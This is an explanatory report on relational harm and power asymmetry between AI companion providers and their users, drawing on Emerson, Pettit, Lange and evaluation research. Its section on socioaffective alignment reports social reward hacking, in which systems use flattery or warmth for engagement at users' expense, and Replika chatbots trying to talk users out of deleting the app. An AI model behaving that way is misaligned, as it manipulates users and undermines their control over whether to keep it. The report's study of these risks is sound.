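# Relational harm from power asymmetry between AI systems and their users, and whether AI safety taxonomies capture it

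## What relational harm and power asymmetry mean

In AI research, relational harm is harm that arises in or through a continuing relationship between a person and an AI system. Some of these systems are AI companions, chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI that companies build for lasting social or emotional contact. Others are general-purpose assistants that people come to use in much the same way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Power asymmetry is an imbalance between two parties in what they know, what they control or how much each needs the other. Researchers disagree about whether the imbalance between users and the companies behind these systems harms or wrongs people, and about whether the lists of dangers that guide AI safety work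 already cover it.

An invented case helps explain the disagreement. Ruth starts talking to a general-purpose assistant in March, mostly about work. By April she is telling it about her partner, and after quarrels she pastes in his messages and asks whether he was being unfair. In May she asks whether to turn down a job in another city, and whether to leave him. The assistant is available at one in the morning, when her friends are not. She sees them less, and a weekly dinner becomes monthly and then stops. Every reply is polite, and a reviewer who read any one of them alone would find nothing to flag. In June the company updates the model. The assistant becomes brisker, drops the running jokes and answers questions about her partner with a short suggestion that she talk to someone. Ruth had no notice of the change and cannot reverse it.

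*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) describes three real updates that changed how chatbots behaved toward users. In February 2023 Luka, the maker of Replika, removed sexual roleplay from the app, and users found their companions of months or years "cold" and "a different person". Character.AI tightened its filters through 2023 and 2024, and familiar characters became evasive. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, and the company withdrew it within days. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), participants counted the sudden loss of a familiar model or companion among harms that had already happened, alongside unsolicited sexual or violent content.

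### Knowledge, control and dependence

By June the company may hold three months of what Ruth has confided. It also knows how it trained the model, what it stores and when the next update is due, and she knows almost none of this. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) addresses a different subject, AI help in manipulating other people, but it notes that an AI system's apparent expertise and lasting memory can deepen an imbalance of power.

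Control is separate from knowledge, since Ruth could know everything about the update and still be unable to stop it. Lange describes three positions in such an interaction (the user, the AI system and the provider, the company that runs it) but only two agents, because the provider determines how the system responds, can alter it at will and can shut it down. Users often choose a companion's name and persona, but within limits that the provider sets and can change. Complaining gives users little more power. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that platforms decide whether and how to address the harms users report, so people who do the work of documenting a harm have no guarantee that they will suffer less from it.

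For dependence there is an old and exact rule. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person has. Power belongs to a relation, he argued, and "X has power" means nothing until one adds over whom. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

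B depends more on A when B is more invested in goals that A helps to meet, and less when those goals are more available elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternatives. For example, a home builder depends more on a lender when he wants the house more and when fewer other lenders will accept him. Emerson gave only the directions of these effects and left their exact form to empirical work. A second equation sets B's power over A equal to A's dependence on B. A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A.

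In this case, the company is A and Ruth is B. Her investment has grown all spring. Her alternatives have shrunk, because she now owes an explanation to the friends she would have phoned in February, which makes them harder to turn to. The company would be barely affected if one subscriber left. Ruth's drift away from her friends may harm her, and by Emerson's rule it also increases the company's power over her, although nobody at the company intended it.

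Emerson stressed that this power is a potential. It shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather resist, so three months of pleasant conversation are compatible with a very lopsided relation. He also described how such relations regain balance. B can care less about what A provides or find it elsewhere, and A can come to need B more or lose its own alternatives, typically because the weaker parties band together. Ruth could start by reviving the dinners. She might instead get used to the brisker manner and stop minding it, but Emerson called that kind of adjustment cost reduction, and it leaves the imbalance unchanged.

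### Harm and wrong

None of this yet amounts to harm. The usual starting point is the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harms as "setbacks to interest", which Encyclopedia.com's entry *Harm* adopts and then narrows. Missing out on a benefit is generally not a harm. Neither is an offence, meaning an unpleasant state of mind that does no damage, although an offence can become a harm if it is bad enough or lasts long enough. Ruth's annoyance on the first evening after the update is an offence, but weeks of lost sleep would be a harm.

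Whether something counts as a setback also depends on what it is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) uses the counterfactual comparative account of harm from philosophy. It compares a companion that has some trait with realistic alternatives, either no companion or one designed differently. Ruth may be better off than she would have been without an assistant, if she would otherwise have spent those nights brooding alone. But she may well be worse off than she would have been with an assistant that asked her in April when she had last seen her friends. A claim that the assistant harmed her is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative.

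To wrong someone is to fail to do what one owes them. Harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A surgeon who withholds a life-saving operation because a competent patient has refused it allows a grave harm but does not wrong the patient. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey, 2017) discusses Arthur Ripstein's example of a wrong without harm. A stranger enters your house while you are out, using burglar's keys that do no damage, and naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet. You are no worse off, but most people agree that he has wronged you. Healey argues that your interests explain this wrong indirectly. Your interests in privacy and autonomy give you good reason to reject any rule that would let strangers use your bed, so you may legitimately expect them to stay out. The stranger wrongs you by violating that expectation, whether or not the nap sets you back.

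Suppose Ruth shrugs off the June update, rings her friends and is fine by July. Then the update did her little or no harm, but she might still have a complaint. Lange holds that companion products can wrong their users even if no update ever hurts anyone. This idea is close to older worries about domination, which means living under a power that someone else can use at will and with impunity. A relational wrong, in this sense, is bad treatment within a continuing relationship, whether or not it leaves the person worse off. Evidence that most users are content would count heavily against a charge of harm but much less against a charge of wrong.

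### What is listed and what is tested

A safety taxonomy is a list of harm or risk categories that people use to decide what to test, report or forbid. An evaluation is a test. A taxonomy can list a harm that no evaluation tests for, and an evaluation can cover one form of a listed harm but miss another. The two are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same document.

Most of the tests discussed here are content-focused evaluations, which judge a model by whether its individual replies are harmful. *AILuminate* (2025) documents a typical one, which the non-profit MLCommons Association built with the AI Verify Foundation. Its twelve written categories define which replies count as violations. Under suicide and self-harm, for instance, a reply may give information about the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse the act. The test uses prompts meant to draw out violating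 replies. Version 1.1 has over 24,000 of them per language, half public and half private, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* The model answers each prompt once. A group of specially trained language models then marks each answer as violating or not, with human raters checking a small share, and the marks determine the model's grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

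One reply Ruth got in April, "I can see why that hurt, and it's reasonable to want an apology," violates none of the benchmark's categories. The specialized advice category covers only financial, medical, legal and electoral matters, not whether to leave a partner. Several hundred of the replies she got would each pass, and each pass would be correct as a judgment on that reply. The benchmark explicitly leaves out hazards that emerge through extended dialogue and the cumulative effects of repeated interactions, and its makers state that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

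*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a paper about AI agents that take actions such as deleting files, explains why the method suits some harms so well. Content harm depends only on the output. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a grader can learn to recognise it from labelled examples without knowing anything about the user. Whatever happened to Ruth also depends on the run of replies, what she did between them and who else she had to talk to. The sentence about the apology might have no effect on a user who still had her weekly dinner. Harm that appears only over repeated exchanges is usually called interaction harm.

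### Rival definitions of relational harm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, proposed relational harm as a new type of harm after studying conversations that Replika users had posted online. The term covers harm to a person's relationships with other people and to their relational capacities, meaning their ability to build and sustain such relationships. They suggest that a system could cause this harm through abuse, including insults, harassment and manipulation, or through algorithmic conformity, which means affirming whatever the user says. Over time, such conformity could weaken skills like seeing another person's side or settling a quarrel. They describe all of this as potential harm and did not measure its consequences.

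Nguyen and colleagues define relational harm differently, as any adverse outcome that arises within or through a user's interaction with, or relationship to, the AI. Their 35 categories include anger, distress, loss of self-trust and divorce. The outcome must be meaningfully tied to the AI, so distress that began elsewhere and that the user merely tells the chatbot about does not count. They distinguish these outcomes from emotional overreliance, a pattern of use in which reliance on an AI for emotional support has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing.

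The two definitions differ on parts of Ruth's case. Her lapsed friendships count as relational harm under both. If the update leaves her distressed, or if she no longer trusts her own judgment about a job offer, Nguyen and colleagues would count that as well. Zhang and colleagues would count it only if it went on to damage her dealings with other people. Her sadness about the quarrels themselves, which she brought to the assistant from outside, counts under neither definition.

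Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, offer a third version, closer to that of Zhang and colleagues. They say that relational harms arise when AI systems that engage with emotion mediate, displace or restructure human attachments in ways that degrade the conditions for reciprocal relationships. They include harm to people around the user, so Ruth's partner and friends could be victims too. The user brings real needs to the bond while the system has no stake in it, and they treat this one-sidedness as a source of harm in itself.

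Each definition has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues clearly define what gets damaged, but their definition excludes the complaint Ruth would be most likely to make in June. The definition from Nguyen and colleagues includes that complaint, but it is so broad that it also includes a flash of anger at a single clumsy reply and overlaps with psychological harm. Ifländer and colleagues make asymmetry part of their definition, which partly settles in advance whether asymmetry harms people.

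This report's working definition of relational harm is harm that arises in or through a continuing relationship between a person and an AI system, and not from one output alone. It follows Nguyen and colleagues on what can be damaged and on requiring a link to the AI, but adds that the relationship must be a continuing one. A slur that would hurt any reader is therefore content harm. A cold reply that hurts Ruth only because of the three months before it is relational harm, if it hurts her badly enough to count as harm at all. The definition leaves out power because a person could become isolated in the same way with a system that she owned and ran on her own computer. Any claim that a company's power helps to cause the harm therefore needs evidence.

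## The view that unaccountable power wrongs users even when nobody is hurt

If Ruth is fine by July, the update did her no lasting damage, so any complaint she still has must be about the power the company held over her. Political philosophers have long had an account of such complaints, called republican after the Roman republic. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to the Roman contrast between the slave, who depended on a master's will, and the free citizen, who could choose as he wished across a standard range of matters, whatever other people wanted. Lange makes a different argument, specific to AI companions, based on the expectations these products create.

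### Power that nobody uses

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, takes as the clearest definition of domination one that Pettit published in 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so with impunity and at will.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

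The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Republican theorists say he is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody would stop him, so the slave has reason to study his master's moods. He would count as free if freedom meant only being able to act "unobstructed by others", as Isaiah Berlin put it. Hamilton adds another of Pettit's examples, a spouse who heaps praise on a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst.

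Pettit counts removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these as interference. "At will" means that nothing checks the powerful party, and it doesn't imply malice. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions, but lets her speak freely at election time, gives her latitude but not liberty, because she speaks by permission. Pettit considers the complaint serious only when it concerns the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as moving home, associating with others and managing their own affairs. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

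Ruth's case meets these conditions only in part. The June update removed her option of talking to the assistant in its old manner, but a café also removes an option when it drops a dish from its menu, and running jokes with a chatbot are hardly a basic liberty. The advice she asked for in May fits the conditions better, because moving to another city and leaving a partner both fall under headings on Pettit's list. A company that can change how the assistant describes those options can also misrepresent them, and the republican complaint applies even if it never does. Laws against deception limit this power somewhat, but Ruth would find it hard to detect a slight bias toward staying.

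Critics reply that on this definition domination is everywhere, a problem philosophers call "cheap domination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) collects their examples: a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours, a persuasive man who could talk the gullible out of their savings, a devoted carer who could throw her patient down the stairs. Some critics conclude that only actual or attempted interference dominates. On that view, the kindly master does not dominate, and neither does a husband whose wife escapes his interference only by ingratiating herself. Frank Lovett's early work takes a more moderate position, that the weaker party must face real difficulty or loss in leaving. A worker who can easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on her boss for him to dominate her. Ruth can open a rival chatbot in a minute, but it would know nothing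 of the past three months. By Emerson's rule, the lack of a good alternative is part of what gives the company power over her. The charge of domination would be unconvincing if she had tried the chatbot twice and abandoned it.

### Whether software can dominate anyone

Ruth talks to the assistant, not the company, so it matters which of them holds the power. On the standard republican view, only agents can dominate, and an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) concludes that automated systems cannot dominate anyone because they have neither wills nor intentions. The paper is about government, and it favors replacing some of officials' discretion with software. A citizen may feel she has to placate a police officer deciding whether to search her, but she has no reason to placate a traffic camera.

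Sparks and Jayaram also consider the objection that software is merely a tool of whoever deploys it. They answer that even a self-serving rule is better than case-by-case discretion, because people know it in advance and can plan around it. Software can do better if citizens have equal influence over it, can contest its decisions and can accept the reasons behind them. But they concede that a bank's lending algorithm that meets none of these conditions simply transmits the will of its creators. A chatbot is much closer to the bank's algorithm than to a statute, because its users have no vote on how it behaves and cannot plan around rules that the company may rewrite overnight.

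The company looks like the dominating party, and republican theory allows for that because Pettit counts organised groups as agents. He defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about some goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Town councils and companies both fit this definition. Pettit adds that an agent must know it has the means to interfere, and a company meets this condition whenever it schedules an update.

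Pettit's examples are councils and teams of lifeguards, but the definition is undemanding enough that a capable assistant might also meet it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the answer depend on how people can explain a system's behavior. They can explain a chess computer without crediting it with intentions, so ascribing free will to it would be over-interpretation. It may not be over-interpretation if a system is so complex that no other kind of explanation is practical. Even if some assistants pass this test, the company remains just as powerful, because it can still retrain or withdraw them. That might change if a system became far more capable than the people overseeing it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that the gap in ability could then be the source of domination. Republicans usually prescribe institutional reform, as when legislators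 change a central bank's mandate, but such reform would not close that gap.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, extends the concept of domination to AI systems that help decide who gets things like medical care and public benefits. Maas counts withholding the means to a goal as interference when one could supply them, so a system that denies someone benefits interferes with her whether or not the denial is justified. Maas argues that the power behind the system is arbitrary because nothing forces it to track her interests. Outsiders cannot see how the system works, developers choose whether to consult the public, and regulation leaves both problems largely in place. More transparency would not be enough. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, compares it to a dictator explaining when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects, who then understand him better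 but still cannot make him serve their interests.

Maas is less clear on whether the software itself dominates. In one footnote, Maas treats an algorithmic system as an agent because, unlike a tree or a mountain, it changes state depending on who interacts with it. Later in the same chapter, Maas calls it shorthand to say that technology dominates, since nobody can separate a system's output from the people who build, deploy and interpret it. The shorthand reading is easier to defend, because a fingerprint lock also responds differently to different people without being an agent.

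Only part of this extension applies to chatbots. Maas stresses that people cannot opt out of the algorithms in hospitals and benefits offices, whereas Ruth could have stopped using the chatbot in April. But the wider definition of interference does cover the June update, since the company withheld a style of conversation it could have kept providing.

Some theorists hold that domination does not require an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes workplaces where algorithms set workloads and cut the paid hours of anyone who falls short, with no human boss for workers to challenge. On structural accounts, the laws, norms and markets that allow such arrangements can themselves dominate. Maas comes close to this view, tracing digital domination to an economic order that leaves innovators largely unregulated. The standard account is more useful for a single user's complaint, though,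 because it identifies someone who could answer it.

### Kolodny's objection

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, in a 2023 book to which Pettit is replying, thinks that people object to masters and despots because of subordination, which means standing as another person's inferior, and that republicans have misdescribed this objection. On his account, subordination is broader than domination in one respect, because a person can be inferior through having less influence or lower status even if nobody has the power to interfere with her. It is narrower in that it exists only where people register it, either because the stronger person uses or welcomes the advantage or because the weaker one submits to it. It is also less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. Finally, it holds only between individual human beings, so ranking a person beneath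 a collective body would be "a kind of category mistake".

Little of this fits Ruth's case. She cannot be the inferior of a corporation, she barely noticed its power before June, and she could cancel at any time. If Kolodny is right about what makes power objectionable, much of the republican complaint against AI companies fails.

Kolodny also argues that republicans must accept that your neighbours dominate you all the time, since they could always band together against you. This follows if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination and any combination of people can count as a will. Pettit replies that this confuses two kinds of possibility. An existing agent may be able to interfere with you, which is a fact about the world as it is. Or some agent may come to have that power, which should worry you only in proportion to its likelihood. Strangers who might gang up on you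 are not yet an agent, but the hostile racists in a café you have just entered already dominate you if each knows that the others would back him in driving you out.

The reply works for Ruth's provider, which exists, can interfere and knows it can, but a firm that might one day buy the provider is only a possibility. Pettit accepts that no company can subordinate anyone, and treats domination and subordination as separate complaints, which seems right. He points out that a person may learn only afterwards that someone had the power to interfere with her basic liberties. This doesn't change what she felt at the time, but she could reasonably mind what she has learned about her earlier situation. Ruth is in roughly that position in June.

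### An argument from expectations

Philosophers who ask whether a chatbot can be a friend usually consider only the user and the machine. Lange thinks this leaves out who controls the relationship. Once the provider is included, the user's attitudes are directed at the assistant, the only one of the three that is not an agent. Ruth trusts the assistant and feels let down by it. The company determines how the assistant behaves, but she neither confides in the company nor addresses it.

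Lange calls the provider's combined power to determine, alter and end the assistant's conduct "constitutive control". The provider need not foresee or dictate any particular sentence to have this control, because it sets the range within which the assistant responds. Nobody has all of this power over a human friend. An employer can shape her working habits and a therapist can influence her outlook, but she can resist them both, and neither can change who she is overnight.

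On this account, commitment, vulnerability and reconciliation between friends depend on the relationship meeting three conditions. These conditions are necessary for a robust two-party relationship but do not guarantee a good one.

| Condition | What it requires | Why a companion fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Each party's contributions come from within the interaction, not from an outsider's specifications | The provider specifies tone, limits and style |
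| Non-control | No outsider can unilaterally determine or alter how either party engages | The provider can change the model, persona, filters or memory at its discretion |
| Non-substitutability | No outsider can replace, remake or discontinue either party while the interaction formally continues | A new model can take over the old chat history overnight |

A participant can be independent and still be influenced by others. A friend's upbringing shaped her, but her dispositions are now her own. Even a barista meets the conditions, because her manager sets the menu and her hours but cannot specify how she chats with regulars. Ordinary turnover does not violate the conditions either. When a doctor retires, the patient starts a new relationship with a new doctor. But when a provider replaces a model, a different participant continues the same conversation with the same history.

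Together these failures give the provider unilateral relationship revision power. The provider can change how the AI relates to the user, and because it acts from outside the interaction, the user cannot hold it to account. Ruth can ask the assistant in June why it has become cold, and it will produce an answer, but the company that made the change is not in the conversation.

Lange claims that it is pro tanto wrong to design an interaction that cultivates the norms of personal relationships while the provider keeps this power over it, though having the power is not in itself wrong. "Pro tanto" means that there is a weighty reason against doing so, which other reasons may outweigh. The argument begins with a financial adviser who wins a client's trust over months of attentive, personal service, and the client tells her about fears and family. The adviser cannot then defend herself by saying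 that she promised nothing and that the client chose to trust her. Lange takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the principle that anyone who knowingly leads another person to rely on them takes on obligations about that reliance. If the adviser was following her firm's playbook for building intimacy, the firm has obligations too, because it designed the reliance, expected it and profits from it. The provider of an AI companion does the same with lasting memory, a warm persona and gradual self-disclosure.

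That establishes obligations that a provider might in principle meet. The other half of the argument is meant to show that something is wrong even if the provider meets them. The firm might compensate clients fairly, give notice of changes and keep every contract, but it still designs its service to produce deep personal reliance and keeps the power to reassign the adviser or close the service. In Lange's view, the firm has given clients good reason to expect a continuity that its structure cannot guarantee. Drawing on work by the philosophers Seana Shiffrin and David Owens, Lange treats this as a wrong separate from any lie, broken promise or injury. It requires neither malice nor a harmful update. A non-profit could commit it, although a company that profits from the gap between what clients expect and what it can guarantee has a weaker case that other considerations outweigh the wrong.

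This second use of the adviser is less convincing than the first. Many people would think that a firm had done enough if it gave notice, paid compensation and kept its word, and that clients should expect staff to move on. Lange replies that companions create different expectations. Someone whose office software fails is disappointed but not wronged, because she expected only performance, but a companion's user expects it to be committed to her, safe to confide in and answerable for how it treats her. The argument therefore depends on whether products cultivate those expectations, and it is strongest for the ones that providers design to be loved.

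Lange describes three implications. The first, normative hollowing, concerns commitment. A friend who hears about a divorce and checks in for weeks takes on an obligation, and she owes an explanation if she then disappears. Ruth's assistant can create the same reliance with the same words, but nobody in the conversation takes on the obligation.

Displaced vulnerability concerns what Ruth has confided. A friend who hears a secret can see how hard it is to tell, has usually confided something in return, and has to face the person who told it if she misuses it. The company may have the logs, but none of these constraints applies to it. A doctor or lawyer takes responsibility for a vulnerability that already existed, but the provider of an AI companion has helped create the one it governs.

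The remaining implication, structural irreconcilability, is that the wrong cannot be repaired through reconciliation. A friend who breaks a confidence can apologise, and even if she refuses, reconciliation was possible. Ruth, however, has nobody in the conversation to forgive. Even if the company reversed the update, it would be making another product decision, not acknowledging to Ruth that it had wronged her.

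The company does not sell Ruth's assistant as a companion, so it may never have meant to cultivate any of this. Lange applies a weaker form of the argument to such products. A provider that can foresee companion-like use and lets it continue engages in "constructive cultivation", and must either design the system to disengage from such use or accept the obligations that come with it. The June update is an awkward case for this view. It made the assistant brisker and had it suggest talking to someone, which is roughly disengagement, but the company made the change without notice, using the power Lange objects to.

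### Test cases and replies

In Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and feeds Christian the words with which he woos Roxane. The two men deceive her, but Lange thinks that telling her the truth would not be enough, because Christian could not answer for words that were not his, and she would not reach Cyrano by addressing Christian. If Roxane knew, however, she could still call Cyrano out from under the balcony, just as Ruth could write to the company, complain in public or sue. Lange responds that the company would then be dealing with Ruth as a customer, and that nothing settled between customer and vendor repairs the relationship in which she formed her trust. Readers who think a complaints department makes a product answerable enough will not accept this response.

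Parents who hire a nanny are a little like an AI provider, since they set her duties and hours and can dismiss her. But they cannot specify her whole manner with the child. If they dislike her temperament, they must hire someone else, so the child bonds with a person whose warmth is her own. A novelist does have constitutive control over a character readers love, and could kill him off in the next volume. Lange replies that novels do not cultivate the norms of friendship through sustained two-way exchange. A calculator app is also under its maker's control, but nobody expects loyalty from it. A customer-service bot may simulate rapport without inviting lasting emotional investment. The wrong therefore requires both outside control and cultivated expectations. It presumably comes in degrees, since a video game whose characters remember and court the player falls between a novel and an AI companion.

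A companion that the user hosts and controls herself is a harder case for the argument. Lange correctly says that revision power is absent here because no outsider holds it. But when that companion promises always to be there, there is still no agent who takes on an obligation, so the commitment is as hollow as it was with a provider. Lange attributes normative hollowing to the provider's position and not to anything the AI lacks, but this case suggests that the AI's own inability to take on obligations explains much of it. Lange's account of displaced vulnerability holds up better, because that vulnerability does disappear when the user controls both the system and its logs.

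A common objection is that users know they are dealing with a product, and that this knowledge cancels any expectation of loyalty. Lange replies that the expectations come from the interaction itself, in which the system remembers users and addresses them personally, and that providers design it so that background knowledge does not govern how people engage. This is plausible as psychology, but Lange also needs the expectations to be warranted, and it is odd to call an expectation warranted when the person who holds it has good evidence that it will fail. The adviser's client had no such evidence. Perhaps the most defensible version of the argument is that the design gives users reasons to expect loyalty, their background knowledge gives them reasons not to, and a provider should not profit from the conflict.

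Lange similarly denies that disclosing something in the terms of service discharges an obligation incurred in the conversation, because the terms operate between vendor and customer, while users' expectations arise in the conversation. An adviser could not escape her obligations by adding a clause that disclaims any fiduciary duty (a duty to act in the interest of someone who depends on one's discretion). A plain reminder within the chat that the company may change the assistant next month would be harder to dismiss, because it would change what the conversation itself leads users to expect.

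Lange does not deny that human relationships are often unequal too. But a more powerful friend or spouse is still part of the relationship, so the other person can confront her, and she also loses something if she withdraws. A provider can alter millions of interactions with one policy change and lose no relationship that it valued.

Lange agrees that the provider's discretion meets Pettit's conditions for arbitrary interference, but does not rest the argument on domination, because domination concerns the capacity to interfere with another agent. The wrong Lange describes lies in cultivating expectations that the arrangement cannot fulfil. A provider that held the same power without cultivating such expectations would still dominate its users, but would not wrong them in this way. The benefits algorithm Maas has in mind is an example, because claimants do not expect it to care about them.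 In Ruth's story, the republican complaint is strongest where the company could slant her choices about the job and her partner, while Lange's is strongest for the lost warmth, which is not a basic liberty.

### Why the complaint does not fit a list of harms

Suppose that in July someone at the company tries to add Ruth's complaint to a list of harms. The categories that Nguyen and colleagues drew up require an adverse outcome, and by then she has none, so describing the complaint in more detail would not help. A list made up only of harms cannot include a wrong that leaves nobody worse off.

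A list of risks would not capture this complaint either. Pettit points out that a person under another's power has two separate grounds for concern: interference may be likely, and she is subject to the power however unlikely its use. A risk register can record only the first. If the company became so trustworthy that interference was almost certain not to happen, the register would rate the risk lower, but the user would be just as subject to the company's power.

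One could classify domination itself as a harm. If harm is a setback to interests, and people have an interest in not living under unchecked power, then a provider harms every user it dominates. This view is consistent, but it would count a contented user as harmed from the day she became dependent, alongside users who had lost their friends or their sleep. Healey's account of the stranger in the bed avoids that result, because an interest can ground a legitimate expectation even when violating the expectation does not set back the interest. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* likewise examines complaints about algorithms as wrongs rather than harms, for instance where systems create circumstances that people cannot reasonably endorse.

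Separating wrongs from harms also makes it harder for critics of AI companies to argue their case. They cannot cite injuries as proof of the wrong, and Lange gives no way to weigh it against the comfort a lonely person may get from a companion. Recording the wrong would require examining the arrangement between company and user, including who can change the assistant, whether users can contest a change, and what the design encourages them to expect. Transcripts would help show what users had come to expect, but most of the other evidence would be in contracts, design documents and the law.

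## The view that relational harm is a separate kind of safety risk

Unlike Lange, whose complaint would hold even if no user were ever hurt, other researchers start from users who are hurt and want AI safety to treat relational harm as a separate category. They began by criticizing test methods, and by 2026 some of them were claiming that the existing categories of harm are not enough.

### From single replies to whole interactions

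In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) call for tests of interaction harms such as unhealthy attachment, manipulation and overreliance. They find three faults with the usual safety tests.

Most tests assess one reply at a time. Harmful behavior can be compositional, where each reply is benign but the repeated pattern does damage. It can also be emergent, appearing only after several turns. If Ruth's assistant takes her side in one quarrel, it does little harm, but taking her side in forty could be compositional harm. If it began calling itself her closest friend in May, but had never done so in March, that behavior would be emergent.

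The usual tests also assume one standard user, although models adjust their replies to the person they seem to be talking to. The tests measure a model's behavior rather than its effects on people. For example, a grader can label a reply empathetic without knowing whether it made anyone dependent.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to build scenarios around what users want and how they use the system, and to measure changes in users' beliefs, feelings and behavior. Evaluators must also decide how to involve people. Chat logs are realistic, but companies seldom share them, and they are poor evidence of causation. Controlled studies can show causation but cost more. Using simulated users avoids exposing real people to harm, but simulated users may not behave like real ones. Most earlier multi-turn tests assumed that the user, unlike Ruth, was trying to break the model.

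They also point out that once experiments with people have linked a pattern of behavior to an effect, evaluators can check for that pattern with an inexpensive static test. This weakens the case against single-reply tests. For example, if experiments showed that users withdraw from friends when an assistant never mentions other people, a test could look for that omission without following anyone for three months.

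The shortage of tests may be large. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025), a doctoral research proposal, reports that 69% of real-world AI harms in an earlier study occurred in human-AI interaction, while fewer than 10% of safety evaluations addressed such harms. But "interaction" here covers far more than companionship, including the case of a model that does almost perfectly on a medical benchmark and less well when ordinary people consult it. Developers have begun to fill the gap. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a multi-turn evaluation for AI companions that varies the user's persona, the companion's character and the length of the conversation.

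### Socioaffective alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want or ought to want. The usual methods assume that a person's goals are settled before the conversation starts. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption fails in a lasting relationship, because the system can change both what the user wants and how she judges its replies. For example, if an assistant agrees with a user for three months and she comes to prefer agreement, her high ratings are partly a result of the assistant's influence. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other.

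Kirk and colleagues focus on whether the user perceives a relationship, and consider it largely irrelevant whether the system reciprocates. They expect that perception to strengthen as systems remember more, adapt to each user and take on more of the user's tasks.

The failure that most worries Kirk and colleagues is "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well on its training objective in a way its makers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social version, a system uses warmth or flattery to get longer conversations and better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Neither the system nor the company has to intend this. Kirk and colleagues also connect it to corrigibility, the older safety principle that people should be able to modify or shut down a system without resistance. Replika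 chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app, but even without such persuasion, a user may keep her companion running because she would grieve for it.

Avoiding this requires deciding what the system should aim for, which they say raises three dilemmas. A system may have to choose between what a user wants now and what would be good for her later. It may shape her preferences so much that her choices are no longer her own. And it may meet her need for company in a way that weakens her ties to other people. Ruth's assistant faced the first and third dilemmas at one in the morning in April, when it could have comforted her or asked about her friends.

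Kirk and colleagues want researchers to study real interactions in natural settings and to make users' psychological responses a main focus. They also want systems to flag troubling patterns early and help users notice dynamics they would reject on reflection. They present these proposals as a complement to existing work. On their account, what went wrong with Ruth would be a failure of alignment, which is already a central safety concern.

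### Affective safety

Ifländer and colleagues think that this proposal goes further than any other but still falls short. In their view it asks how systems should relate to users, and leaves open which emotional effects should be impermissible. They propose a new class, affective safety, for risks that would not exist, or would take a fundamentally different form, if humans were not emotional beings. They call a system affectively unsafe if it meets two conditions:

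1. It represents, infers or optimises over people's emotional states, or it causally influences them.
2. This interaction with emotion causes harm even under normal conditions of deployment.

The first condition excludes very little, since even a weather app influences emotions when it forecasts rain for a wedding. The second is more restrictive, and its reference to normal deployment means a company could not answer the charge by blaming misuse. Harm here includes setbacks to psychological well-being, emotional autonomy and the capacity to regulate one's own feelings, whether or not the person recognises them as harmful.

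Ifländer and colleagues then sort affective harms along three axes.

| Axis | Positions on it | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Single turn, multi-turn, long term | Three months of agreement |
| Who is harmed | Individual, group, third party, society | Ruth, and perhaps her partner and friends |
| What the system does with emotion | Detects it, elicits it, or does both within a sustained interaction | Sustained interaction |

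They regard long-term harm as different in kind from harm that occurs within a few turns of conversation, because it can change what people expect of others and how they judge their own feelings. The scheme also covers many harms unrelated to AI companions, such as software that labels the same expression as sadness in a woman and anger in a man.

Relational harm is one type within this class, and it has three dimensions. The first is parasocial attachment, a bond with someone or something that cannot return it. Because the bond is one-sided, the user bears all the harm, including grief when an update changes the companion. This imbalance of stakes differs from the imbalance of power that Emerson described. The provider matters in this account mainly because it chooses the training objectives and issues the updates.

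The second dimension is displacement and degradation, two claims that need separate evidence. Human relationships involve friction, misunderstanding and repair, and designers usually try to remove all of these from a chatbot. Someone used to talking to a chatbot may find other people harder to put up with. Ruth's weekly dinner stopped, which is displacement, but that doesn't show whether she has become worse at handling disagreements, which would be degradation.

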